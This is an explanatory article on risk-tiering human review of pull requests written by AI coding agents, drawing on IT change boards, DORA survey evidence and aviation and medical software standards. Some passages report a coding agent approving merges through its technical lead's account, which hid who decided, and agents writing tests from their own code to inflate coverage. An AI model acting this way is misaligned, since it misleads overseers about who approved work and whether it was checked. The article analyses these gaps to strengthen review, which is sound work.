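# Risk-tiered review of code changes made by AI agents

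## What a review tier decides

In risk-tiered review, an organisation sorts proposed software changes into review tiers by the damage they could do. A change's tier decides how closely people check it before it takes effect. A spelling correction in a help page may go in without review, while a change to the login system waits for one or two engineers to review it. IT departments, aviation authorities and makers of medical devices worked this way long before AI. Software teams now have a pressing reason to do the same because coding agents, AI systems that write and submit code changes with little step-by-step direction, produce more changes than people can read.

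Most of these changes arrive as pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes submitted for checking before they join the main code. GitLab calls them merge requests, and Meta calls them diffs, though elsewhere a diff is only the lines that a change adds and removes. According to *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's yearly count of activity on its code-hosting platform, agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of September's pull requests, up from 17% in March. Agents' pull requests came to 110 million that month, and Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, notes that GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the true share is probably higher.

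*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates that autonomous agents raised the number of commits (saved units of work) by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%, as reported in *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026). It attributes the gap to human bottlenecks later in the process. At Apache DataFusion, an open-source project, open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) attributes the backlog to pull requests now taking far less effort to create than to review.

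Prioritising review by risk is a popular proposal, but so far there is little evidence that it works. In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) read 50 documents by vendors, project maintainers and other practitioners. Fourteen proposed this approach, but none of the measurements in the collection tested whether it improves review.

### One change, from pull request to release

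*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) traces a typical agent-written change at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is technical lead. The work began on a branch, a line of development separate from the main code. Four commits on the branch carried a coding agent's marker, and the whole change was 922 lines. The pull request was opened from an engineer's account.

The pull request then went through continuous integration (CI), the set of automated builds, tests and scans that run on a proposed change. Bashi's CI inspected the code without running it and then ran the test suite, and GitHub blocked the merge until the required check passed. A script then brought the branch up to date with the main code. This changed the pull request, so the new version needed its own passing check and approval. It got both, and less than a minute later the technical lead's account merged it into the main code.

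Merging changes the code that a team builds on, but users don't get that code until the team releases it. Bashi merged 772 pull requests into its main branch in twelve weeks and released five times in that period. Other teams release every merge within minutes. The careful ones use a staged rollout, sending the change to a small share of machines or users first and widening only if nothing breaks. If something breaks, they can revert (undo) the change. The revert rate, the share of merged changes that a team later undoes, roughly measures how many bad changes get through, though it misses any harm that nobody notices.

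A review tier sets how much human attention a change must get after it passes the automated checks in CI and before it is merged.

### Who reviews, who approves, who merges

"Auto-merge" is an ambiguous term because it combines three decisions. Reviewing means reading the change and judging it. Approving means recording an acceptance that the platform counts towards its rules. Merging means joining the change to the main code. GitHub's auto-merge feature automates only the merging, once the pull request has met every requirement, and those requirements may include approvals from two people. In arguments about agents, the sense that matters for review tiers is the more usual one, which is merging without a human approval once the required automated checks pass.

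GitHub (2022) acknowledged that a user could have GitHub Actions, its service for automated jobs, supply the required approval and so merge a change that no second person had read. The company added a setting to prevent this, but left such approvals allowed by default to avoid breaking existing workflows. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), the company's AI assistant can now also submit an approval that counts towards the number a repository requires, but only if someone has switched this on.

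From 3 October, every merge into the main branch at Bashi, except those by dependency bots, had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of these 263 merges, the only approval came from a coding agent using the account of Manji, the technical lead. The agent was sometimes passing on Manji's decision and sometimes making its own, but nobody recorded which.

This is a reason to be wary of statistics on who controls merging. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) examined 29,585 pull requests involving coding agents, mostly from mid-2025, and found that even with the tools that start nearly all the work themselves, agents authorised fewer than 0.1% of merges. But they identified agents by account type and name, a method that would attribute Bashi's merges to a human because the agents there worked through people's accounts. Chung and Hassan warn that when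 software carries out a merge, the logs show which account executed it but not who made the decision.

A usable tier therefore has to specify who or what reads a change, approves it and merges it. For documentation, an AI reviewer might read the change and software might merge it without a person's approval. For login code, two people might have to read and approve the change, after which it hardly matters whether a person or a script merges it.

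### Blast radius, likelihood and reversibility

Blast radius is how much of a system, and how many users, a faulty change could affect. It, the likelihood of a defect, and how easily a team can undo the damage are easy to confuse with one another. A new colour for the checkout button reaches every customer, but it is unlikely to hurt anyone and the team can revert it in minutes. A one-off script that deletes one client's old records has a tiny blast radius, but no revert will bring the records back. A rewrite of tangled scheduling code may well go wrong, but if the code only sends out an internal newsletter, the failure is only a nuisance.

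*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) accordingly proposes an AI agent that would score the probability of a defect separately from the change's architectural impact. Reversibility deserves its own place as well. A crude way to put the parts together is

loss = users affected × harm per user per hour × hours until the team undoes the change + whatever no revert can restore.

A staged rollout that starts with 1% of users cuts the number affected a hundredfold, provided the fault appears at that stage. Good monitoring cuts the number of hours the fault lasts. Neither does much to reduce the severity of the harm, so a change that could expose passwords or destroy data is worth checking beforehand, even if the team reverts faults very quickly.

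### Sorting changes, and the one risky file

Policies sort changes in four ways, often in combination.

- **By path:** a path rule sets the tier from the names and locations of the changed files, as in the example in GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026), where any change to authentication files needs two reviews from the security team.
- **By size:** the number of changed lines or files sets the tier, on the theory that a small diff leaves less room for error and is easier to check.
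- **By the system touched:** the tier follows from the service that the change will affect, such as payments, whatever the files are called.
- **By a model's judgement:** a model estimates the risk from the change itself, as at Meta, where *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a combination of risk scores and an AI reviewer.

A pull request often contains files from different classes. Rojas reports that 87% of agent-started pull requests on GitHub change more than one file, compared with 79% of the others. Normally the whole pull request takes the highest tier of any file in it, because a merge takes in all the files together. If forty files are documentation and one controls when a login session expires, the login file sets the tier, since the documentation does nothing to reduce the damage that file can do. Averaging over the files would hide the login file and make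 it easy to avoid review by adding more documentation. Files that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination, as when application code starts to use a permission that an infrastructure file has just widened.

Teams are some way from following this rule. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined agent pull requests that change both application code and infrastructure files, and found that 43% to 56% merged with no human inspection. Those that people did review stalled for 16 to 50 hours. Applying the highest tier would ensure that people review these pull requests, but it would also lengthen the queue, so it is sensible to have the agent split the pull request and let the documentation go ahead separately.

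### When a review pays

Whether a given change deserves a human reviewer comes down to a short calculation. Take a change that has passed CI. Let p be the chance that it is harmful all the same, L the loss if the harm gets through, d the chance that a reviewer would catch the harm, and c the cost of the review, delay included. If the change merges unread, the expected loss is p × L. If someone reviews it, the organisation pays c for certain and still suffers the loss when the change is harmful and the reviewer misses it, which makes c + p × (1 − d) × L. The review is the cheaper course when

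c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L,

and this simplifies to

**p × d × L > c.**

The numbers below are invented for illustration, with an engineer's hour at $100.

| | Documentation fix | Login change |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| d, chance that the reviewer catches it | 50% | 50% |
| L, loss | $200 | $200,000 |
| p × d × L, value of the review | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| c, cost of the review | $25 (15 minutes) | $100 (1 hour) |
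| Does the review pay? | No | Yes |

Both answers are clear-cut. Reviewing the documentation fix would pay only if a mistake in it cost $50,000. A mistake in some documentation could cost that much, for instance on an installation page with commands that customers copy and run, and such a page belongs in a higher tier. The review costs used here are, if anything, low. Bhati cites a Google figure of about 60 minutes for the time a change's author spends getting the average change through review, which doesn't include the reviewer's time.

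The same arithmetic applies to choosing between one reviewer and two. After one review, the login change still has a 1 in 200 chance of being harmful. A second reviewer is worth most when they know something the first does not. If the second catches half of what the first missed, that is worth another $500, but if both look for the same things, the second may catch only a tenth, which is worth $100, just enough for the organisation to break even.

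The weak spot in practice is d, the chance that the reviewer spots the harm. If the reviewer skims the login change and d is 2%, the review is worth $40 and costs $100, or less if skimming is quick. Under the rule, that review isn't worth having, and the remedy is to improve it or to reduce L by other means. There is some reason to worry about d. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a seller of AI review tools, in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CI lowers p by removing the faults that are easiest to see, so a reviewer may find the remaining ones harder to catch. Both engineers at Bashi told Manji that their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff.

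The formula also uses average losses, so a company that one bad breach would put out of business should spend more on review than p × d × L.

### False lows and false highs

All this assumes that the organisation has put the change in the right tier. A high-risk change placed in a low tier (a false low) gets too little review, while a low-risk change placed in a high tier (a false high) gets more review than it needs.

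On the numbers above, a false high wastes about $25. A false low that lets a login change merge unread saves the $100 cost of a review but loses the review's $1,000 value, for a net loss of $900. That is about 36 times the cost of a false high, so it makes sense to assign doubtful cases to the higher tier.

Suppose 10,000 changes auto-merge as documentation, but 1% of them are really login changes. The 9,900 true documentation fixes have an expected loss of 20 cents each, or $1,980 in total. The 100 login changes wrongly rated as low risk have an expected loss of $2,000 each, or $200,000 in total, which is 99% of the tier's expected loss. If only one of the 10,000 were a login change, it would still account for about half of the expected loss.

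The better an organisation's upper-tier reviews are, the larger the share of its remaining expected loss that comes from false lows. Suppose another 900 login changes go to the right tier. If reviewers there catch half of the harmful ones, the reviewed changes still carry an expected loss of $900,000, which is more than the false lows carry. If a stricter process catches 95%, the reviewed changes carry only $90,000, and the 100 false lows, fewer than 1% of all the changes, account for more than two thirds of the total.

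An auto-merge tier can save money even if it merges some false lows, which are changes wrongly rated low-risk. If each harmful login change causes a loss of $200,000, the tier saves money until about one change in 37 is a false low. If the loss is $20 million, the limit is about one in 4,000, which is hard to verify. A team that rereads 300 randomly chosen auto-merged changes and finds no false lows can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 4,000, it would have to reread about 12,000 changes and find none.

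*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* calls false lows a potentially critical drawback of sorting by risk and recommends continuously monitoring how the system routes changes. But if every doubtful change goes to a higher tier, false highs fill the same queue as the changes that need close attention, and tired reviewers catch less. If d for login changes falls from 50% to 40%, each login review loses $200 of its value, which is the cost of eight unnecessary documentation reviews.

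## IT change management and the evidence on approval boards

Many IT operations departments base their rules for checking changes on ITIL (Information Technology Infrastructure Library), a handbook for running IT services that a British government agency developed in the 1980s. Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report* repeats a figure from Axelos, ITIL's later owner, that at least 90% of the Fortune 500 have adopted it. ITIL defines "change" broadly. The definition in O'Reilly's *Value Streams for New Services* covers adding, modifying or removing anything "that could have a direct or indirect effect on services", which includes replacing a disk or opening a firewall port as well as deploying new code.

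### Standard, normal and emergency changes

ITIL sorts changes into three classes. A standard change is a routine, low-risk change with a documented procedure, such as adding memory to a virtual server. The organisation authorises these changes in advance, so staff can make them whenever they need to.

A normal change is one that can wait and that nobody has authorised in advance. Staff assess, authorise and schedule each one separately. Normal changes range from minor upgrades to replacing a bank's core system, so Metro State University's *Change Enablement* makes the depth of assessment proportional to the risk.

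An emergency change can't wait, usually because a service is down or a security hole is open. A smaller group with the power to decide quickly authorises it. BMC, which sells IT management software, notes that scheduling and documentation are lower priorities for these changes. If the normal process takes two weeks, an engineer in a hurry has a reason to call an ordinary change an emergency.

### What a change advisory board does

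For normal changes, the traditional checkpoint is the change advisory board (CAB), a panel that usually includes people from operations, security and the affected business departments. A typical request goes through these steps:

1. An engineer files a change request. ITU Online's *Change Management ITIL* lists what belongs in it: what will change and why, who asked for it, the expected outcome, the service affected and the preferred time.
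2. A change manager classifies the request. Standard changes go ahead at this point, and emergencies go to the smaller group.
3. Staff assess the remaining requests for risk, dependencies on other systems, effects on customers and limits on timing.
4. The board meets, often every two weeks, and goes through the list. Members look for clashes, ask about testing and about the plan for undoing the change, and then approve, postpone or reject it.
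5. The change manager puts approved changes on a calendar, and someone carries them out in the agreed window. In many companies this can't be the person who made the request.
6. Afterwards, staff record whether the change worked.

Board members generally judge a description of the change rather than the change itself. In the earlier formula, p × d × L > c, a board has a high c because every request waits for the meeting. It probably has a low d for coding errors because nobody in the room has read the code. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from a research group at Google Cloud, makes the similar point that people so far from a change may not understand its implications. A board can, however, catch a problem that no single diff contains, such as two teams planning to work on the same database on the same night.

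ITIL 4, published in 2019, renamed the practice "change enablement" and gave the power to authorise changes to a "change authority". This can be a board, a manager or a colleague who reviews the work, and Metro State's guide counts automated testing as a way to decentralise authorisation. ITSM.tools' *Change Enablement in ITIL 4* describes this as correcting a common misconception that the previous edition required every change to go to the board. Whether or not that edition required it, many companies had sent every change to a board.

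### From the standard change to auto-merge

The standard change is a precursor of auto-merge. In both, someone with authority approves a type of change once, and after that nobody approves the individual instances. *ITIL and Change Enablement*, from the service-desk software vendor Giva, describes how, once a user has met the change manager's criteria, later requests of that kind are approved automatically.

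Metro State University's *Change Management* requires a standard change to have a defined trigger, well-known and proven tasks, and authority given in advance. In a code repository, the trigger might be a path rule that matches only documentation files. The team gives authority in advance by writing that rule, and CI does some of the work of the proven tasks.

The case for approving routine IT changes in advance applies only partly to code changes, which are much less repetitive. An operator who adds memory to a server follows the same steps every time, so the original assessment still describes the job. Fifty documentation pull requests have fifty different contents and share only a location. Dependency updates produce similar diffs, each raising a version number, but the code behind each new version is different and the team may never have seen it. A team that approves a type of code change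 in advance therefore relies more on trust than an IT department that approves a procedure.

### What the DORA surveys found

Most of the evidence on whether approval boards make changes safer comes from one series of surveys, which Nicole Forsgren led with Jez Humble and Gene Kim. The programme later became DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) and joined Google Cloud. DevOps is the movement to have developers and operations staff work closely and release software in small, frequent steps.

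Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* drew on more than 9,200 responses from 110 countries. IT performance was lower where deployment needed outside approval, for instance from a board, and higher where technical teams reviewed their own members' code. Outside approval made no difference to how quickly organisations restored service after a failure and had a negligible effect on the number of failed changes. The researchers concluded that boards greatly reduced speed while adding almost no stability.

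Forsgren, Humble and Kim repeated the argument in their book *Accelerate* (2018), using the surveys from 2014 to 2017. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes the book as linking outside approval to slower delivery and slower recovery, and as finding no correlation with the change fail rate, the share of changes that degrade a service and need a fix. By contrast, the 2014 report found no effect on recovery. The book calls outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all" (quoted by Harness, which sells deployment tools), but it still recommends a light process based on peer review.

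The most detailed test is in DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), which had almost 1,000 respondents. They rated statements, listed in DORA's *Survey Questions*, including that an external body must approve production changes and that a senior manager must approve all significant ones. They also rated statements about whether they knew the steps from "submitted" to "accepted" and were confident of getting through them in time. The researchers used the answers to build two measures, one of heavyweight approval and one of a clear process.

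The researchers also sorted respondents into four performance groups by how often they deployed, how long a change took to reach production, how fast they restored service and how often changes failed. Respondents with heavyweight approval were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group. Those with a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the highest group. The researchers looked for a link between formal approval and lower failure rates and found no evidence of one.

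They did find support for the explanation that slow approvals might do harm by leading teams to save up changes and release them in larger batches. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of causing a failure. A release with one change fails 1% of the time, while a release with twenty fails about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰). The expected number of faulty changes is the same whether twenty changes are released separately or together, but when a large release fails, the team has to search all twenty for the cause, and reverting the release removes nineteen good changes along with the bad one.

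### How much the surveys can show

Two of the four measures behind the performance groups are about speed, and a board that meets every two weeks slows delivery almost by definition, so the figure of 2.6 is not a measure of danger. It also doesn't mean that most organisations with boards did badly, since only 12% of respondents were in the lowest group. If half of all respondents had heavyweight approval (an assumption for illustration), about 17% of that half would be low performers, compared with about 7% of the other half.

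The finding on failures is weaker than it looks because the measure is crude. Respondents estimated their own fail rate by picking a band, and the lowest band ran from 0% to 15%. The typical respondent in each of the top three groups picked that band, so a board that cut failures from 12% to 4% would have left the answer unchanged. Every failure also counted equally, whether it was a broken newsletter or a payments outage, so the measure would barely reflect the value of a board that mainly prevented one disaster a decade. In 2014 the fail rate had not correlated with any specific practice, so the survey didn't detect a benefit from automated testing on this measure either.

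Reverse causation is another difficulty. Octopus Deploy, which is critical of boards, says companies sometimes set them up after a run of failed deployments, and Amazon added approvals after outages in its online store. If a company created a board and its rate of failed changes fell from 40% to 30%, the average for companies without boards, a survey taken then would find no difference between that company and those without boards, even though the board had prevented a quarter of the failures. DORA's survey measured companies at a single point in time in this way. Following the same companies before and after they introduced or abolished a board would be much more informative.

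Company size also makes the evidence harder to interpret. DORA found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and suspected that the causes were heavy process and tightly coupled systems, in which one team's change easily breaks another's work. In Puppet's 2020 survey, 23% of companies with fewer than 500 people had medium or high levels of traditional approval, compared with 47% of those with more than 1,000. Because large companies have old, entangled systems as well as boards, it is hard to tell which makes them slow.

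Puppet found that firms with a lot of traditional approval were nine times more likely to have an inefficient change process, but this headline figure is of limited use because Puppet partly defined efficiency as needing only one approval and waiting less than two weeks. A more interesting result is that companies combining heavy approval with heavy automation were the most satisfied with their process, even though they had the lowest efficiency of any group and scored poorly on implementing changes. They also reported that staff often rubber-stamped changes or bypassed the process. People's confidence in a control is evidently a poor guide to whether it works or whether staff follow it.

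DORA recruited survey respondents through its own and its sponsors' contacts and asked them to pass the survey on. It acknowledges that the sample probably leaned towards organisations familiar with DevOps, whose staff may be more inclined than most to blame approval boards for problems.

The claim that boards slow delivery holds up fairly well, since the mechanism is obvious and the surveys agree. It is much less certain that boards do nothing for safety, because DORA's surveys found no evidence of a benefit but would have missed a moderate one. Still, a control this burdensome should have some evidence in its favour, and the surveys found none despite several opportunities.

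### The case for boards

Forrester's *The New Change Management* offers the best-argued defence of change management, partly because it concedes so much. It gives change management three legitimate purposes (coordination, reducing risk and leaving an audit trail) and says all three remain when a company adopts DevOps. In Forrester's research, effective change management had some of the strongest correlations with service availability, but sending every change to a board had no correlation with availability, business results or fail rates. Forrester also objects to using *Accelerate* as evidence against change management itself, because *Accelerate*'s research compared centralised with decentralised approval and didn't test whether a process should exist at all.

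Coordination is probably the strongest of the three arguments. A peer reviewer who reads a diff carefully may not know that the finance department closes its books that night. DORA partly accepts this argument and recommends that boards stop approving individual changes but keep notifying and coordinating teams, and advise on decisions such as whether to accept more risk for an earlier launch.

Regulation is a weaker reason to have an approval board than many companies assume. Companies often have boards because someone read a rule, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounts or the change-management criterion of the SOC 2 security audit, as requiring one. Regulatory frameworks do often require separation of duties, meaning that no one person controls a change from start to finish. According to both DORA and Puppet, a company can usually meet this requirement by keeping a reliable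 log and having someone other than the author review and approve each change. DORA also found that organizations in highly regulated industries, including financial services, could achieve high performance.

Coding agents complicate that substitute for a board. If an engineer tells an agent what to write and then approves the result, it's unclear whether anyone but the author has approved it. When an agent approves changes through a person's account, as at Bashi, the log can show a separation of duties that didn't exist.

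When outside approval is unavoidable, the route a request takes seems to matter. Octopus Deploy found in its compliance research that development teams got more done when requests went through their own manager first, even compared with a single-step approval that left the manager out. It suggests that other departments respond faster to a manager who has already checked the request.

Critics and defenders of approval boards largely agree that the level of review should depend on a change's risk. DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common pitfall, because people then have no attention left for the changes that need it, and it recommends flagging high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny. Forrester criticizes companies for applying heavy process to low-risk changes. The evidence for this advice is indirect. The surveys suggest that sending every change to a board doesn't help, but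 they don't show that any particular method of sorting changes by risk does.

### Approval when AI writes the code

DORA has since studied AI. In *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, Harvey and DeBellis (2025) conclude from a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses. In *DORA 2025*, Harvey (2025) reports that AI raises throughput in delivery but often reduces stability. Harvey told TechTarget that the gains were "not a huge improvement".

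The 2025 report again favours small batches. Sev (2026), in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, highlights its advice that small batches and strong version control protect against the instability, since AI makes it tempting to commit huge blocks of code. Teams seem to be doing so. DX's *AI in engineering Q2 2026 benchmarks research readout* (2026), from a company that sells productivity measurement, puts the growth of the average pull request at 42 to 72 lines and warns that reviewers are more likely to rubber-stamp large ones. Changes now grow because agents produce code with little effort, but reviewers face the same problem as they did under boards, when changes grew because approval took so much effort.

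DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) tells companies to expect a temporary drop in productivity and a period of instability when they adopt AI, partly because of the effort of checking what AI produces, which it calls the verification tax. Google Cloud, presenting the report, says that testing and change approvals often become bottlenecks as coding speeds up, and that companies must scale them to match. In the report's financial example, AI pays for itself in about eight months, but InfoQ quotes the authors' warning to treat the calculations as a "high-uncertainty estimate".

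A board is unusually hard to scale. A board that spends two hours on 40 requests gives each one three minutes. If agents triple the number of requests, each gets one minute unless the board meets more often or reviews fewer of them. The easiest way to reduce the number it reviews is to add more types of change to the list of standard changes.

### How a pre-approved list decays

A longer list of pre-approved change types carries its own risk. Each approval rests on an assessment made at one point in time, and the type stays on the list even as what was assessed gradually changes.

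A pre-approved change can become riskier when the systems around it change. Suppose a company approves "restart the report server" as a standard change when the server produces only internal charts. Two years later, another team is using the server to calculate customers' bills. The restart procedure is the same, but its blast radius has grown, and nobody had a reason to review the list of standard changes. The same thing can happen to a path rule. A team might let changes to its documentation folder auto-merge when the folder holds only help pages. If someone later puts the instructions for the team's coding agents there, an auto-merged text edit can change how every agent writes code.

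Standard changes go through immediately while normal ones wait, so people have an incentive to describe new work as an instance of an approved type. As a result, the type sometimes comes to cover changes the board never considered. For example, the board may have approved "Update a configuration value" with the text of a banner in mind. If people later use it to change a timeout, and then a limit on payments, each step looks like a small extension of the last. The work can also pass from a trained operator who would notice something odd to a script or an agent that may carry on.

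A good track record makes this harder to see. Suppose a type has run 1,000 times without trouble, and a change elsewhere then raises its chance of failure to 2% per run. The team should expect one failure over the next fifty runs, but has a better than one in three chance of seeing none. Even after one failure, the overall record is 1 in 1,050, which still looks excellent. The first 1,000 runs are weak evidence of present risk because conditions have since changed.

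Drift of this kind is worse than an occasional filing error, which produces only one false low. Once a whole type of change has drifted, every later instance is a false low, even though each one follows the rules.

The remedy is to make approval of a type expire. When an organisation adds a type to the list, it can record the assumptions it relied on, such as which services depend on the server or what the folder contains, and name someone to recheck them on a fixed date or whenever the system changes. Another good rule is to return a type to individual approval after one incident, until someone has reassessed it. This rule draws on Giva's optimistic description of standard changes as ones that never cause an incident. Teams can also reread a random sample of a type's recent changes to find any that no longer resemble what they originally approved.

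## Aircraft and medical software: scrutiny set by possible harm

Unlike IT departments, which pre-approve types of change, makers of aircraft and medical devices rate each software component by how badly people could be hurt if it failed. They usually do this before anyone has written the component. Later changes inherit the component's rating, regardless of their size.

### Levels A to E in airborne software

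Most airborne software follows DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepts the standard as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets the airworthiness rules.

The rating comes from a separate safety assessment of the whole aircraft. Engineers list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. A blank altitude display is a nuisance, because the pilots can turn to a backup, but a display that shows a believable false altitude could lead them to fly into a hill. The worst effect determines the rating, which determines how many objectives the developers must meet. For each objective, they must provide evidence that they have met it. One objective,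 for example, is that the source code does what its requirements specify.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew struggling to cope | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or much heavier workload | 62 | 5 |
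| D | Minor: inconvenience, such as a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The totals match those in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025). Sources differ on how many objectives need independence. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives 33, 21, 8 and 5, three more at every level, probably because it includes three objectives about dealing with the certification authority.

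DO-178C uses the severity of a failure to decide how much checking software needs. It doesn't use the likelihood of a coding error, because the statistical methods that work for physical devices don't work for software, as Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. Engineers can measure how fast a valve wears out, but a coding error is there from the first day and does nothing until the right inputs arrive. Aircraft engineers do still limit how often a system may fail, down to once in a billion flight hours for a catastrophic failure.

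### What the extra objectives add

*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-178C level by level. At level D, developers show that the software's requirements follow from the aircraft's and that the finished program meets them, but no objectives require review of the source code. Level C adds 36 objectives, which cover the detailed design, the source code and a basic measure of how much of the code the tests run.

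Level B adds only seven objectives to level C, and level A adds two more. Level A applies when a failure could destroy the aircraft, and it differs from level B mainly in requiring independence for 12 more objectives, meaning that someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

Independence means that a different person checks the work. That person doesn't need to be in a separate company or reporting line, according to *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a paper from LDRA, which sells testing tools. Independence is meant to stop one misreading of a requirement from ending up in both the code and its test. At level B, 13 of the 18 objectives that require independence concern verification, and the rest are quality-assurance checks on whether the team followed its own process. At levels C and D, only the quality-assurance checks require independence.

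A coding agent that writes a function and then its tests has no independence in this sense. If it has misunderstood the requirement, its tests will check for the same wrong behavior and CI will pass. A second agent running the same model may well misread the requirement in the same way, even though it appears under a different name in the log.

There is less evidence for these particular levels than their reputation suggests. Holloway and Graydon repeatedly found no explanation, in the standard or its supporting documents, of why a given set of objectives was enough. The committee members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed much less on why, and least on why objectives were assigned to particular levels. DO-178C records the consensus of experienced engineers rather than a measured relationship between the amount of checking and the number of accidents.

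### One condition and three kinds of coverage

Coverage measures how thoroughly a set of tests exercises the code, and DO-178C requires more of it at higher levels. Suppose an alarm must sound if there is smoke in the front hold or the rear hold, but a programmer types "and" instead of "or".

| Smoke in | Required result | Result with "and" by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Both holds | Alarm | Alarm |
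| Neither hold | Silence | Silence |
| Front hold only | Alarm | Silence |
| Rear hold only | Alarm | Silence |

Levels A to C require statement coverage, which means that the tests run every statement at least once. A single test with smoke in both holds runs the line that sounds the alarm, and the faulty code passes.

Levels A and B require decision coverage, which means that the tests must make every decision come out both true and false. One test with smoke in both holds and another with smoke in neither meet this requirement, and the faulty code passes again.

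Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), required only for level A software, means that the tests show each condition changing the outcome by itself. If the code joins the two smoke conditions with "or", the tests must include smoke in the front hold only, in the rear hold only and in neither. If it joins them with "and", the tests must include smoke in each hold alone and in both together. Either way, the team has to test with smoke in just one hold, which exposes the mistake if the code uses the wrong operator.

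MC/DC trades some thoroughness for fewer tests. A decision with n inputs needs at least n + 1 tests under MC/DC, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. For 36 inputs, that is 37 tests compared with about 69 billion, which would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second. Hayhurst and colleagues report that about 81% of the logical expressions in five level A systems had only one condition. MC/DC requires nothing beyond decision coverage for those expressions, so any extra tests are for the remaining fifth.

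If the programmer had forgotten the rear hold, the tests could cover all the remaining code without ever putting smoke there. DO-178C addresses this by requiring engineers to write tests from the requirements and measure coverage afterwards. Code that no test reaches then indicates a missing requirement, a missing test or a function that nobody asked for. An agent told to raise coverage can easily write tests from its own code instead, expecting whatever the code already does, which produces high coverage but very little evidence that the code meets its requirements.

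### Classes A, B and C in medical devices

IEC 62304, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for medical device software, has three classes. The letters are in the opposite order from aviation's, so class C is for software that could do the most harm. Each class adds to the requirements of the one below it.

| Class | Worst harm | Main documents | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No injury | Development plan, requirements, release records | Tests of the whole system |
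| B | Non-serious injury | Adds the software architecture | Adds checks of each unit and tests of units working together |
| C | Death or serious injury | Adds a detailed design for each unit and interface | Adds stricter criteria for units, such as fault handling and boundary values |

When manufacturers classify software, they must assume that it will fail, with a probability of 100%. A team can justify a lower class by showing that something outside the software would prevent the harm, but not by citing good programmers or a clean record. For example, a mechanical limiter that caps an infusion pump's flow at a safe rate would prevent a software fault from delivering a fatal dose. A limit check inside the same program doesn't count, because the team must assume that the program has failed.

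The original 2006 edition gave credit only for hardware controls, and a control could lower the class by one step. Since IEC's *Amendment 1* in 2015, manufacturers may also count an independent software system or a clinical procedure, and software that could otherwise kill can drop to class A if the remaining risk is acceptable. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, presents outside controls as a way to reduce documentation. This is legitimate, but the lower class is justified only if the control is reliable, and a nurse who is supposed to double-check every dose is much less dependable than a mechanical limiter.

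Software that nobody has classified yet counts as class C. A pull-request policy can copy this by sending any file that matches no rule to the highest tier.

According to the amendment, a second edition was already in progress. National committees rejected a draft in 2021, so the amended 2006 text stayed in use.

The medical convention sets p, the likelihood term, to 1 in the earlier rule for when a review pays, p × d × L > c. This is sensible for an infusion pump but would make reviewing changes to a website expensive. With p at 1, a review of a documentation fix would be worth $100 on the earlier figures and cost $25, so every spelling correction would get a reviewer. Pull-request policies therefore have to take likelihood into account, even though people may be tempted to estimate it too low.

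### The worst failure, and proof of separation

In both industries, a component takes the level of the worst failure it can contribute to, even indirectly. Suppose a cockpit computer runs one program that shows the aircraft's altitude and another that logs cabin temperatures for the maintenance crew. If the programs share memory, a bug in the logger could overwrite the altitude value, and if they share a processor, a logger stuck in a loop could freeze the display. Because the logger can contribute to a false altitude reading, it takes the display's level despite its trivial function.

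Developers can avoid this only by demonstrating separation, which aviation calls partitioning. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* notes that under DO-178C only partitioned components can have individual software levels. The developers would have to show that the logger can't write to the display's memory, use more than its share of processor time or block a data channel that the display needs. Without that proof, the two programs count as one component at the higher level.

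Safety then depends on the partition. If software enforces it, that software takes the highest level of any component it protects, because a fault in it would let faults in one component affect the others. DO-178C also makes the integrity of the partition an objective at level D, so the partition must be checked even for components at that low level.

In medical software, too, the highest safety class of any component sets the class of the whole system. The other components inherit that class unless the manufacturer documents how it has segregated them.

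Most code repositories would fail this test. A date-formatting helper in a web application typically runs in the same process as the login code, with the same memory and permissions. A path rule that puts the helper in a low tier relies on a separation that nobody has shown to exist. Splitting the application into services with separate permissions can provide some real separation, and is a good first step for an organisation that wants to auto-merge more changes safely.

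### Qualifying compilers, code generators and other tools

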